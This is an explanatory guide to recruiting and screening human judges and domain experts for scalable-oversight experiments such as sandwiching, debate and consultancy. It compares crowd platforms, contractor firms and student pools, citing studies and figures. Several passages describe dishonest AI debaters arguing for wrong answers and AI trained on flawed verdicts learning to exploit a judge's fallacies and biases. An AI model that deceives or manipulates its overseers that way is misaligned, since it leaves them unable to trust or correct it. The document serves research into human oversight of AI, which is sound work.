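# Recruiting and screening human participants for AI oversight experiments

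## What human judges do in an oversight experiment

An oversight experiment tests whether a person can tell when an AI system is wrong about something it knows better than they do. Researchers choose questions whose answers they already know, let the person, called the judge or overseer, read or question an AI's work on them, and count how often the judge reaches the right answer. These experiments belong to the field of scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems with methods that still work after the systems become more capable than their supervisors.

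The problem matters because much of AI training relies on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they preferred. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces a model that merely sounds truthful.

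Whether people can judge correctly has to be tested with people. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that machine learning research alone could not settle this question, and that experiments could start before AI improved because human experts could play the AI's part. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but the results may not apply to humans. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debates made human judges more accurate and had mixed effects on model judges. Results also differ between groups of people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 benefited more from debate than sceptical judges did.

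### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

Sandwiching places a model between non-experts, who know less about a task than it does, and experts, who know more than the non-experts and check the outcome. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, using medical advice as her example. People with no clinical training try to get sound advice from a language model, and clinicians grade the result afterwards. The experts must not take part before the grading. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the three roles, with a user who knows little about software as the non-expert, and measures an oversight method by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

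In debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In Irving and Askell's example, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose when an equally able opponent is looking for them.

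In consultancy, a single AI argues for an assigned answer, with no opponent, and the judge decides whether it is right. If the AI argues for Bali, for example, the judge does not know whether the experimenters gave it the right destination or the wrong one. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the AI scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and as a worst-case version of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use has the same structure. Blind trust works much better when the chatbot is usually right, though, so an experiment with such a model has to compare its judges' scores with the score they would get by always deferring to it.

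A session in Michael and colleagues' study gives an idea of the work. The judge read a question about a science-fiction story, with two candidate answers, but never saw the story itself. Before any argument, the judge stated a probability for each answer. Two debaters who had the full text then wrote opening statements of up to 750 characters, at most 250 of them verbatim quotation. The judge could reply with questions or doubts, revised the probabilities, and either stopped or asked for another round. The judge's score was

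$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends at 90% on the right answer scores about −0.25. Stopping at once on 50% scores −1, and stopping at once with 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Over many debates the best policy is to report one's real degree of belief and to stop when another round is unlikely to teach much. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, with a leaderboard for motivation.

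### Naive accuracy and the capability gap

To interpret a judge's score in any of these designs, one needs to know the judges' naive accuracy, which is the share of questions they get right without help from the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 judges through the crowd platform Prolific and gave them two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Unaided, the judges got 55% right, which is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The same score on four-choice questions, where guessing yields 25%, would reflect a fair amount of knowledge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the same baseline and calls it "naive judge".

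The capability gap is the difference in knowledge or skill between the judge and the AI (or human expert) being judged. Recchia and colleagues gave each judge four questions, chosen so that the model answered three correctly when asked directly. The gap in accuracy was 20 percentage points.

Researchers can look for an existing gap or create one. Recchia and colleagues looked for one in subjects most people have never studied. Michael and colleagues created one by withholding the story from the judges. Because the stories were fiction, the judges had almost no basis for guessing the answers, and in 91% of debates their opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%. Carro and colleagues recruited non-experts and withheld nothing from them, but wrote questions on ten scientific and technological developments that the public is unlikely to know well. They relied on benchmark leaderboards to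 show that the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, was more capable than its judges, and they concede that this measure is limited. A leaderboard ranks systems across many tasks, while the experiment depends on the gap on the specific question being judged.

### A worked case: Bowman and colleagues

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were the first to test Cotra's proposal, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used two sets of four-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about stories of about 5,000 words, and judges had five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story. The researchers used published answer keys in place of the experts.

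The judges came from Surge AI, a data-labelling company that qualified, trained and paid them (at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers). Ten judges took part, five on each task. They answered 100 questions while chatting freely with a 52-billion-parameter model, and then a different 100 alone. After each question they were told the correct answer, which a real overseer would not be.

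The results include only eight of the ten judges. In each group, one person scored far higher unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Both also beat the model's best score. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating but thought it more likely that the two were unusually good at trivia and at speed-reading. They removed both because sandwiching requires judges who know less than the model.

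| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked plainly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored far higher than either unaided people or the model alone. The gap between unaided people and the model was smaller than the headline result suggests. On MMLU they tied when the model was plainly prompted, and the model pulled ahead only with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. Removing two of the five participants also affected this comparison. With all five included, the unaided average would have been about 63% on MMLU, above the plainly prompted model, and about 57% on QuALITY, just below it. Bowman and colleagues call the removal a real but unavoidable selection effect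 that makes it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help at all.

Researchers also disagree about what the judges contributed. Bowman and colleagues gave much of the credit to cross-examination, in which judges asked for specific facts, reset the conversation and tested each option separately. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the MMLU conversations, they found that those ending in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns against 5.6 for those ending in a wrong one. They suspect that judges used a simpler strategy, answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. But hard questions also lead to long conversations, so the correlation does not show which explanation is right.

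Rough arithmetic on the published figures makes the suspicion more plausible. If a judge either knows an answer or guesses among the four options, an unaided score of 57.2% on MMLU means knowing about 43% of the questions. If the judge answers those and accepts the answers of a model that gets 57.2% of the rest right, the pair scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the actual 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%, so real cross-examination could explain more of the result there. On that task, Recchia and colleagues found no link between length of conversation and accuracy. These assumptions make the simple strategy look better than it is, because people do not know exactly what they know, and a question that stumps a person may well be harder for the model too. The near-match on MMLU may therefore be partly luck, but it shows that a human-model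 team can look impressive without the human ever catching the model in a mistake.

That kind of success depends on judges knowing things the model does not, and the advantage shrinks as models improve. Later models have far surpassed the one Bowman and colleagues used in 2022, so that experiment's accuracy figures don't show how much people add to a current system. In Recchia and colleagues' own study, where judges had little knowledge of their own to apply to the questions, people with a model scored 71%, below the 75% they would have got by accepting the model's direct answers. The design of the 2022 experiment is still relevant, as is the problem of the two participants who were too good for it.

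### Two demands that pull against each other

A judge has to be weak enough on the subject for a capability gap to exist, but able and willing enough to follow an argument, notice a contradiction, and keep paying attention when the material is dull. Irving and Askell suggest, as an intuition only, that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. Debate might then work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it, because the debaters would exploit the judge's biases. If this is right, an experiment with poor judges could lead researchers to reject a method that works with good ones.

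Participants who are both ignorant and able are hard to find, because people who read fast and reason carefully have often picked up a good deal of general knowledge. Bowman and colleagues' two outliers may be examples. Selecting for skill then closes the knowledge gap, while selecting for ignorance can bring in people who would do badly at any careful reading task, with or without an AI.

Experimenters can create a knowledge gap between debaters and judges by withholding information from the judges. Because no judge had read the stories, Michael and colleagues could use very able people. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. These judges could easily have understood the stories if they had read them, whereas someone overseeing an AI's work in an advanced field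 may lack the concepts needed to understand it. Quotations from the source will not supply those concepts.

Judges' willingness to make an effort is a separate problem. Bowman and colleagues' judges each sent in several pages of comments, even though they received no bonus for accuracy. Larger studies cannot count on that much effort. Recchia and colleagues excluded and replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or missed more than three of the comprehension questions in the instructions.

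### The recruitment funnel

Researchers deal with these demands in steps, and each step narrows the group of people who end up in the data. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge AI debates about detective stories and reported numbers for several of these steps.

1. The target overseer is the real-world person whom the judges stand for. For Liu and colleagues this is roughly an annotator whose verdicts would train a debating model. For Bowman and colleagues it is someone supervising a system that outperforms the best human experts, and nobody can recruit that person yet.
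2. The pool is the source of judges: Prolific for Liu and colleagues, Surge AI for Bowman and colleagues, a university for Michael and colleagues.
3. Qualification decides who may start. Liu and colleagues required fluent English and an approval rate of 100%, meaning that requesters had accepted all of a worker's past submissions. Other teams set a test.
4. Exclusion during the task removes people for what they do once they are in it. Of 400 completed submissions, Liu and colleagues threw out 31, from people who had failed a check on the story or read faster than 400 words a minute.
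5. Dropout removes people who leave of their own accord. Recchia and colleagues meant to invite back Prolific users who had already sat a reasoning test and who reported no professional experience of law or medicine. So many fell away that the team opened the study to any British user with an approval rate of at least 97% and a suitable computer.
6. The analysed sample is whoever remains: 369 people for Liu and colleagues, four per task for Bowman and colleagues.

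Each step changes the population to which the measured accuracy applies. In symbols, a study estimates

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{in the pool, qualified, not excluded, finished})$$

while the researchers want to know $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{target overseer})$. The two can differ even when every step is sensible. Dropping people who skim is good practice if the target overseer reads with care. If the real overseers will be annotators hurrying through a queue, some of the 31 people whom Liu and colleagues excluded may have resembled them rather well.

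## Choosing between crowd platforms, contractors, freelancers and students

Where researchers should recruit judges depends on the target overseer, meaning the people the judges stand in for. An AI developer could train its model on verdicts from a few dozen carefully chosen employees, thousands of contract annotators, or its own customers. Any of these groups could be the target overseer, and the same debate protocol might work with one and fail with another. A research team therefore cannot tell whether a participant pool is suitable until it has chosen its target overseer.

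### The best judges or typical ones

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argue for seeking out exceptional judges, by analogy with forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who stayed ahead for years. They succeeded because of specific methods and habits of thought, which improved with practice and worked even better in teams. If "superjudges" also exist, a developer could find or train a small group of them for important decisions, and the average person's ability would matter little.

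Irving and Askell acknowledge gaps in this idea. Skill at judging arguments about medicine may not carry over to arguments about software. Good judges are also hard to identify when nobody knows the correct answers, and Irving and Askell propose debate for exactly those cases. They suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, or of people who had more time to think, but warn that any such filter could bias the selection. Selecting for agreement with the majority, for example, would exclude the one person who notices a mistake that everyone else misses.

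The argument for using typical judges is that debaters learn to persuade the judge whose verdicts train them. If that judge falls for a certain fallacy, the AI learns to use it. Developers who buy verdicts from ordinary annotators therefore need to know how ordinary annotators behave. The first question Irving and Askell list is whether debate would give a good result with an untrained judge picked at random.

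A study with the best available judges tests whether any human can make the protocol work, while a study with typical judges tests whether it will work for its likely users. If debate fails with excellent judges, it will probably fail with weaker ones too, and if it succeeds with hurried crowd workers, it will probably succeed with careful specialists. But success with a university debate team is only weak evidence that debate will work with crowd workers, and failure with crowd workers may only mean that they misread the question. In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, on theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. A team that expects its protocol to work therefore learns more from typical judges, and a team that expects failure learns more from the best ones. These inferences assume that better judges do better under every protocol,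 which is likely but not certain.

Researchers who want typical participants also have to specify the population, because a typical annotator differs from a typical adult and a crowd sample may resemble neither. According to *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, Prolific's nationally representative samples have quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, so they may not match the population on education or income. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro et al., 2024), a study of 13,053 respondents, found that samples with demographic quotas were more representative, but their respondents were often less attentive and honest. Two attention checks early in the study improved the responses without making the samples less representative.

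### Crowd platforms

Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which opened in 2005, is an online marketplace for small jobs. Workers choose from a list of tasks, each with a description and a price. Prolific works similarly but caters to researchers and maintains its own participant pool. CloudResearch first sold a toolkit that filtered MTurk's workers, and has since been moving its customers to Connect, a platform with a separate pool.

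Crowd platforms give researchers access to a very large number of people, although nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many. MTurk has over 500,000 registered workers, but some of those accounts may be inactive, and Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) called its population small and potentially overused in *Online panels in social science research*. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, reported more than 200,000 participants in an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research* (2026), while the company's undated sales page, *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes*, gives a figure above 300,000. Recruitment is also fast. A 2020 study collected 500 responses on Prolific in about two and a half hours.

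Researchers can filter workers by country, number of completed tasks, and approval rate. A careless worker can still have a high approval rate, because universities usually expect researchers to pay everyone who finishes a study, whatever the quality of their answers (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*). In *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021), the median self-reported approval rate was 98% on both MTurk and Prolific, and the rate did not predict data quality. Recchia and colleagues' threshold of 97% would have admitted at least half of those users.

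Prolific and CloudResearch also offer filters based on what participants report about themselves, but people sometimes give false answers to get into a study. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research* describes a Vanderbilt University team that tried to recruit twins online and found that most of the pairs were not twins. An oversight experiment that asks for people without legal training or programming experience relies on the same kind of self-report, and someone who wants the work has a reason to hide that background.

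Market-research panels, such as Qualtrics Panels and Dynata, invite people who have already joined and decide what to pay them. These panels are awkward for oversight experiments for two reasons. Cohen and colleagues note that panel services often limit studies to about 20 minutes, which is tight for a judge who has to read several rounds of argument. They also note that outside suppliers bid for each study, so two studies with the same service may draw on different people.

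### How the platforms compare

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study led by Prolific researcher Andrew Gordon, compared 13 samples from ten platforms, with 5,200 respondents in total. The platforms were direct panels, where one company recruits and manages its own participants, marketplaces, which draw on outside suppliers, or hybrids of the two. Direct panels did better than hybrids, and hybrids better than marketplaces, on almost every measure of how people behaved in the survey. These differences between groups of humans were several times larger than any effect of AI agents posing as participants.

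Direct panels charged more per response but cost less per usable one. Bradley put the price of a respondent who met a 90% quality threshold at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. Prolific, itself a direct panel, paid for the study. Retraction Watch reported in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that two of the authors work for the company and a third used to advise it. The price gap is so large that direct panels could still be cheaper per usable response even if the study were quite biased, but the exact figures deserve caution.

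*Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025), which was funded by a college rather than a platform, compared answers from 100 people on Connect, 100 on Prolific and 400 on MTurk. All were paid $1.15 to take the same survey, for which Kay wrote 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who read the statements should tend to agree with one and disagree with the other, so the two answers should correlate negatively across a sample. The correlation was clearly negative for 21 of the pairs on Connect and 23 on Prolific, but clearly positive for 26 on MTurk. Kay attributes the MTurk result to many workers giving the same answer to item after item without reading.

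The usual remedies did not fix the MTurk data. Kay recruited another 600 workers who had each completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, and again 26 pairs correlated positively. He then removed everyone who answered too fast, repeated one answer over half the survey, or missed at least two of four attention checks. This excluded 61% of the experienced workers, compared with 47% of the unfiltered group, so the experience and approval requirements had, if anything, selected more careless people. Seven pairs still correlated positively among those who remained.

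Other recent comparisons reached the same conclusion about MTurk but rated its rivals less favorably. OConnel and colleagues (2025), in *Caution when Crowdsourcing*, judged that only 10% of 354 MTurk participants and 43% of 345 Prolific participants produced high-quality data. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, used laboratory participants and AI agents as benchmarks and found high-quality data on some platforms but not others. Because researchers define high-quality participants differently, only the rankings of platforms, not the percentages, can be compared across studies.

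Older studies support the same conclusion. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared MTurk, Prolific, CloudResearch, Qualtrics and an undergraduate pool. Participants on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than the others, including the undergraduates, to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had read. At equal base pay, a high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on MTurk. Peer and colleagues ran the first of their two studies in September 2020, without quality filters, and analysed data from 2,429 people. They measured honesty by offering a small bonus for each puzzle that participants said they had solved and including one unsolvable puzzle.

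| Source of participants | Passed both attention checks | Understood both sets of instructions | Did not claim to solve the impossible puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 69% | 81% | 84% |
| MTurk | 46% | 42% | 55% |
| MTurk through CloudResearch, unfiltered | 47% | 45% | 55% |
| Qualtrics Panels | 23% | 52% | 78% |
| Dynata | 22% | 51% | 69% |

Three of the study's five authors worked for Prolific. Its rival CloudResearch soon objected that the study had not used CloudResearch's list of approved participants, repeated the study with that list, and reported better data than Prolific's. This is also a company's own statement. Peer and colleagues' second study, in March 2021, used filters and found high data quality on both Prolific and CloudResearch and low quality on MTurk. Douglas and colleagues reached the same conclusion, as did Kay for CloudResearch's newer platform. On this evidence,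 MTurk is a poor choice, and there is no strong reason to prefer either Prolific or CloudResearch over the other.

Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue against blaming the platform in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers, not recruitment platforms*. Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science, for *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, that one notorious set of MTurk results came from a survey that was long, boring and badly paid. He expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. Bad design surely makes people careless, and judging dull arguments for an hour is likely to bore them. But bad design cannot explain Kay's results, because his participants all took the same short survey for the same money.

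Response quality on a platform can also change over time. Cohen and colleagues cite an early comparison that found no difference between Prolific and MTurk, and later reports that poor responses on MTurk had become much more common from mid-2018. A reader of an older oversight experiment needs to know how good the platform's responses were when the researchers collected the data.

All these comparisons use surveys, so they measure how many people read and answer in good faith but not how many can judge a debate. Careless judges also distort results, and how they do so depends on the design. On two-choice debates they score about 50%, which makes every protocol look worse. Where the AI is usually right, they can make the results look better by accepting its answers. In Recchia and colleagues' study, blindly accepting the model's direct answers would have scored higher than the real judges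 did.

### Contractor firms

Data-labelling companies recruit, test and pay workers on a client's behalf. Surge AI supplied Bowman and colleagues' judges, and Pareto.AI supplied judges for Khan and colleagues' 2024 debate study.

Pareto.AI's account of that project, *Advancing AI alignment through human-judged LLM debates*, is partly an advertisement. The company says it found 20 people through referrals, and recruited and trained them in less than a month. It describes a qualification test and a week of feedback, and says it promised the workers a certain number of hours to keep them. The researchers could talk to the judges directly and change the task from week to week. In the account, Dan Valentine, one of the researchers, says other providers took weeks to arrange a first call and could not offer this flexibility. He had read hundreds of the judges' written explanations and praised their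 consistent quality.

That praise comes from someone who used the data, so it is better evidence than the company's own description. But Pareto.AI does not state how many people it tested or how many failed, so readers cannot work out how unusual the 20 were. The company calls them "experts" and later describes the result as oversight by "non-expert human evaluators". Both terms can be right, because the judges were good at judging and had not seen the stories under debate. Still, a headline about non-experts could easily lead readers to imagine average members of the public.

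People also tend to refer friends and former colleagues, who are likely to resemble them in education and outlook, so 20 judges from one network may be less varied than 20 strangers. A researcher can ask the firm for people with a certain background but sees only the candidates it puts forward. A firm that screens for ability can also supply people who are too able, as may have happened with the two judges Bowman and colleagues removed.

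Contractor firms suit experiments fairly well when the target overseers are the people whose verdicts would train a model, as is common. Developers buy much of their training data from such firms, so the firms' judges may be similar to those people. Contractors suit studies that need long sessions, written explanations and several weeks of work, but are much less suitable when a study needs hundreds of different people.

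### Freelance sites

On a freelance site such as Upwork, the researcher posts a job and hires applicants one at a time, based on the work history, ratings and hourly rates in their profiles. The researcher can also interview applicants or pay them for a trial task, and can message freelancers later to bring them back. Hiring this way takes time, which makes it impractical for a one-hour study that needs 200 people.

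Freelancers advertise what they know, so freelance sites are useful for finding specialists. The sites are awkward for an experiment that needs people who don't know the subject, because profiles don't list gaps in knowledge. A job advertisement for judges of AI debates will also attract people who are interested in AI. A vague advertisement avoids this but leaves applicants unsure what the work involves.

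Ratings on these sites probably have the same weakness as approval rates, since clients gain little by leaving a bad review for someone they will never hire again. The percentages in the platform comparisons above come from survey platforms and panels, not freelancers, so a team that hires freelancers has to measure their attention and comprehension itself.

### Students, university staff and the research team

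Many psychology departments run a participant pool, in which students sign up for studies through software such as SONA and earn course credit for taking part. The department's enrolment limits the size of the pool, which empties between terms. In Douglas and colleagues' comparison, undergraduates from such a pool did worse than Prolific and CloudResearch participants, so students evidently don't always make an effort.

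Students whom a team selects and pays for regular work can come back every week and learn a complicated protocol. Michael and colleagues hired members of a university debate team, who already spent their free time analyzing arguments. But there are few such students, and they know one another, so one judge can share an opinion of a debater or a trick with the rest. Like these students, university staff are easy to reach and call back, and they are likely to be more educated than most annotators.

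An experimenter can sit in the same room as students or staff and see who is doing the work, an advantage that has grown recently. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who built an AI agent that passes as a human survey-taker, told the Association for Psychological Science that researchers may have to go back to student samples for this reason. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, considers the fear premature, though he has a commercial interest in the question.

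Members of the research team are the quickest judges to recruit, but their verdicts are the hardest to interpret. They understand the task from the first day, care about the result and cost nothing extra. They also know the hypothesis, and they may know how often the adviser lies, how the dishonest debater was instructed and what kind of question the team likes to choose. Even a scrupulous researcher cannot forget these things. Nearly a third of Michael and colleagues' participants belonged to the research team. Team members are ideal for checking that the instructions make sense and the software doesn't crash. If their verdicts enter the main analysis, the paper should report accuracy with and without them.

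### Using the same people again

Researchers can usually invite good judges back, whichever pool they use. *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci, 2014) describes how to do this on MTurk, and the platform Testable advertises private panels that researchers build from their earlier studies. Celebi and colleagues recommend recruiting in two stages, with a short baseline study open to many people and a main study open only to those who did well in the baseline.

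Whether the extra stage saves money depends on the numbers. Suppose that a share $q$ of the pool is usable, the baseline costs $b$ per person, the main study costs $m$, and a share $r$ of the people invited back return. Without a baseline, each usable judge costs $m/q$, because the researchers pay the unusable ones too. With a baseline that sorts people perfectly, each usable judge costs

$$\frac{b}{q\,r} + m$$

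The baseline saves money when $b < r\,m\,(1-q)$, where $b$ is the cost of the baseline, $r$ is the return rate, $m$ is the cost of the main session, and $q$ is the usable share of the pool. Suppose the baseline costs $1, the main session costs $12, and 60% of people return. If 43% of the pool is usable, as OConnel and colleagues found on Prolific, a usable judge costs about $16 with the baseline and $28 without it. If 90% is usable, the baseline raises the cost slightly, from $13.33 to $13.85. No baseline sorts people perfectly, and Recchia and colleagues found that the return rate can be very low.

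The drawback of calling people back is that they are no longer new to the task. Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci found that crowd workers are likely to take part in several related experiments. Such people recognise the format, remember earlier explanations of what the study was about, and can guess which result the researchers hope for, which some then try to produce. Switching platforms only partly solves this, because many workers use more than one. In Peer and colleagues' first study, 43% of MTurk participants also used Prolific at least several times, and 21% of Prolific participants also used MTurk.

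More experienced participants don't consistently give better or worse data. Peer and colleagues found that people who spent more hours on MTurk gave better data, while heavier users of Prolific gave worse data. They suggest that the MTurk result may simply reflect practised workers being better at spotting attention checks.

Returning judges can learn more from oversight experiments than returning participants learn from most surveys. After a few sessions of debate and consultancy, a judge knows that one of two debaters is always wrong, that a lone adviser is wrong half the time, and perhaps that liars tend to quote less or hedge more. Researchers at New York University used returning judges when they tested debate on programming questions. The five judges, hired through Pareto.AI, could not program, but they had all judged debates for Khan and colleagues and so needed little new instruction.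 Each of two pilots produced only ten debates and ten consultancies.

After the pilots, the researchers dropped the project in that form and blamed the models. On easy questions the models argued too weakly for wrong answers, and on harder ones they made too many mistakes whichever side they were on. The researchers took the judges' high accuracy against a lone adviser as a sign that the dishonest models were not persuasive enough. That is probably right, but the judges had read many AI debates and were well placed to spot a weak argument. Newcomers might have been fooled more often. Because all five judges were experienced, the pilots could not separate the effect of weak arguments from the effect of the judges' experience.

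Judges' experience matters less when comparing protocols if every judge works under both, as these five did. It can still favour one protocol, for instance if judges learn to distrust a lone adviser faster than they learn to compare two debaters. A team can guard against this by recording how many debates each person has already judged, including for other teams, and by adding a group of newcomers. On crowd platforms, the team can also use account numbers to exclude earlier participants.

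First-time judges are unrepresentative, however, if the target overseer is an annotator who judges AI arguments for a living. That annotator will have seen thousands of arguments and will know the usual tricks, so newcomers' early mistakes are weak evidence of how oversight would work after a month on the job.

| Pool | How people enter | Filters | Calling people back | Judges within reach | Common problems |
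|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | Open an account and pick tasks from a list | Country, tasks completed, approval rate | Possible by worker account | Over 500,000 registered, fewer active | Careless answers that approval filters miss |
| Prolific, Connect | Join a pool that the company screens, then pick studies | Approval rate and self-reported traits | Possible by participant account | More than 200,000 on Prolific, by its own count | False self-reports, people who have done similar studies |
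| Market-research panels | Join a panel and wait for invitations | Demographic quotas | Difficult, because suppliers change | Very many | Inattention, limit of about 20 minutes, unknown pay |
| Contractor firms | Referral or application, then the firm's test | Whatever the firm agrees to | Easy while the contract lasts | Tens | Undisclosed selection, judges who know too much |
| Freelance sites | Apply for an advertised job | Profile, ratings, interview, trial task | Easy | As many as the team has time to hire | Applicants with an interest in the subject, inflated ratings |
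| Students and staff | Course credit, or direct hiring | Course, year, interview | Easy until they leave | Tens if hired, hundreds in a large department pool | Low effort for credit, similar backgrounds, gossip |
| Research team | Already there | None needed | Easy | A handful | Knowledge of the hypothesis and the design |

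## Recruiting and verifying domain experts

Oversight experiments need experts for two jobs. Some supply the correct answers that researchers use to score the judges. Others act as judges, reading an AI's work in or near their own field and deciding whether it is right. A good candidate for one job can be a poor one for the other, so a team should know which job it is filling before it advertises.

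### Writing the answer key and judging the AI

An expert who writes or checks an answer key has to know the answer or be able to work it out. Speed hardly matters, and a few people are enough if they are reliable. They may look things up and argue with colleagues, but they must not use the AI under test, because its mistakes would end up in the key and be scored as correct. Some contractors use AI anyway. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), several people who reviewed ChatGPT prompts reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools.

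Expert judges have to know less than the AI about the question, or there is no capability gap to study. A cardiologist who already knows the right treatment, for example, can judge the AI's answer without a debate. Teams can recruit judges from a neighbouring specialty or set questions that specialists find hard. Hard questions come closer to the case that most worries safety researchers, in which the best available overseer is a specialist and the AI is more capable than the specialist.

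Judging also takes skills that subject knowledge doesn't supply. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most participants began by marking the answers themselves and comparing the results with the AI's marks, which all four groups found inefficient. They proposed concentrating on a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks, only afterwards. An expert judge may therefore need practice at deciding what to check.

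### What counts as an expert

Researchers use the word "expert" for very different people. Faas and colleagues called all 12 of their participants experts because they had graded student work before and knew the subject. They were 20 to 32 years old. Some were bachelor's students in computer science, and others were doctoral or postdoctoral researchers in psychology. A former tutor is a sensible choice for checking marks on a first programming test, but a reader who sees only "domain experts" may imagine someone much more senior.

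In *Deep Academic Survey*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that writes literature reviews. Three "domain experts" ranked its output against that of other systems. Two were senior doctoral researchers and one was a research scientist, all with a background in AI. An appendix states that "domain expert" does not mean a specialist for every topic. Nine of the 30 topics were outside computer science, including the discovery of battery materials, and the experts were not asked to verify every technical claim.

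The three evaluators all agreed on 63 of 72 comparisons. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.726. This shows that they applied similar standards, but it is much weaker evidence that the review of battery research was correct, because three AI researchers could all be impressed by the same confidently stated mistake. Xu and colleagues, to their credit, describe their evaluators clearly enough for readers to see this problem.

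A paper that relies on experts should report at least four facts about them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Fact | What readers learn from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | What training the person completed, and how the team checked it | Medical degree and current licence, looked up in the public register |
| Subfield match | How many questions fall within the person's own specialty | Cardiologist, with 40 of 120 questions about the heart |
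| Years of practice | Whether the person has used the knowledge, and how recently | Nine years as a specialist, still seeing patients |
| Test score | How well the person answers questions of the kind in the study | 26 out of 30 on separate questions from the same source |

The test score is the most informative of the four because it measures the knowledge the study depends on. But it is circular if the same small group writes both the test and the answer key. The team can reduce this problem by using only questions whose answers nobody in the field disputes, but these tend to be easy.

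### What GPQA shows about experts and outsiders

In 2023, Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, domain experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions. Two other groups then tried to answer them: people with PhDs in the relevant field, and people highly skilled in other fields, who had more than 30 minutes and unrestricted access to the web.

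The experts got 65% right, or 74% after the researchers discounted identifiable mistakes. The outsiders got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If people either know an answer or guess among the four options, the outsiders knew or found about 12% of the answers, and the experts about 53%.

The outsiders' low score is encouraging for anyone recruiting judges, because it suggests that good scientists can still lack knowledge outside their own field. On questions like these, a team could recruit physicists to judge arguments about biology without hiding any source text from them. The physicists would lack some of the concepts, as a real overseer might. The score also depended on what was available on the web at the time, so anyone who repeats the test today has to stop participants from asking a language model.

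PhD holders working in their own discipline disagreed with the answer key on about a third of the questions. Some disagreements were careless mistakes, some may have been faults in the question, and others probably arose because a doctorate covers only a small part of a discipline. A surface chemist may do little better than a well-read outsider on a question about organic synthesis. One person with the right degree is therefore not enough to settle hard questions.

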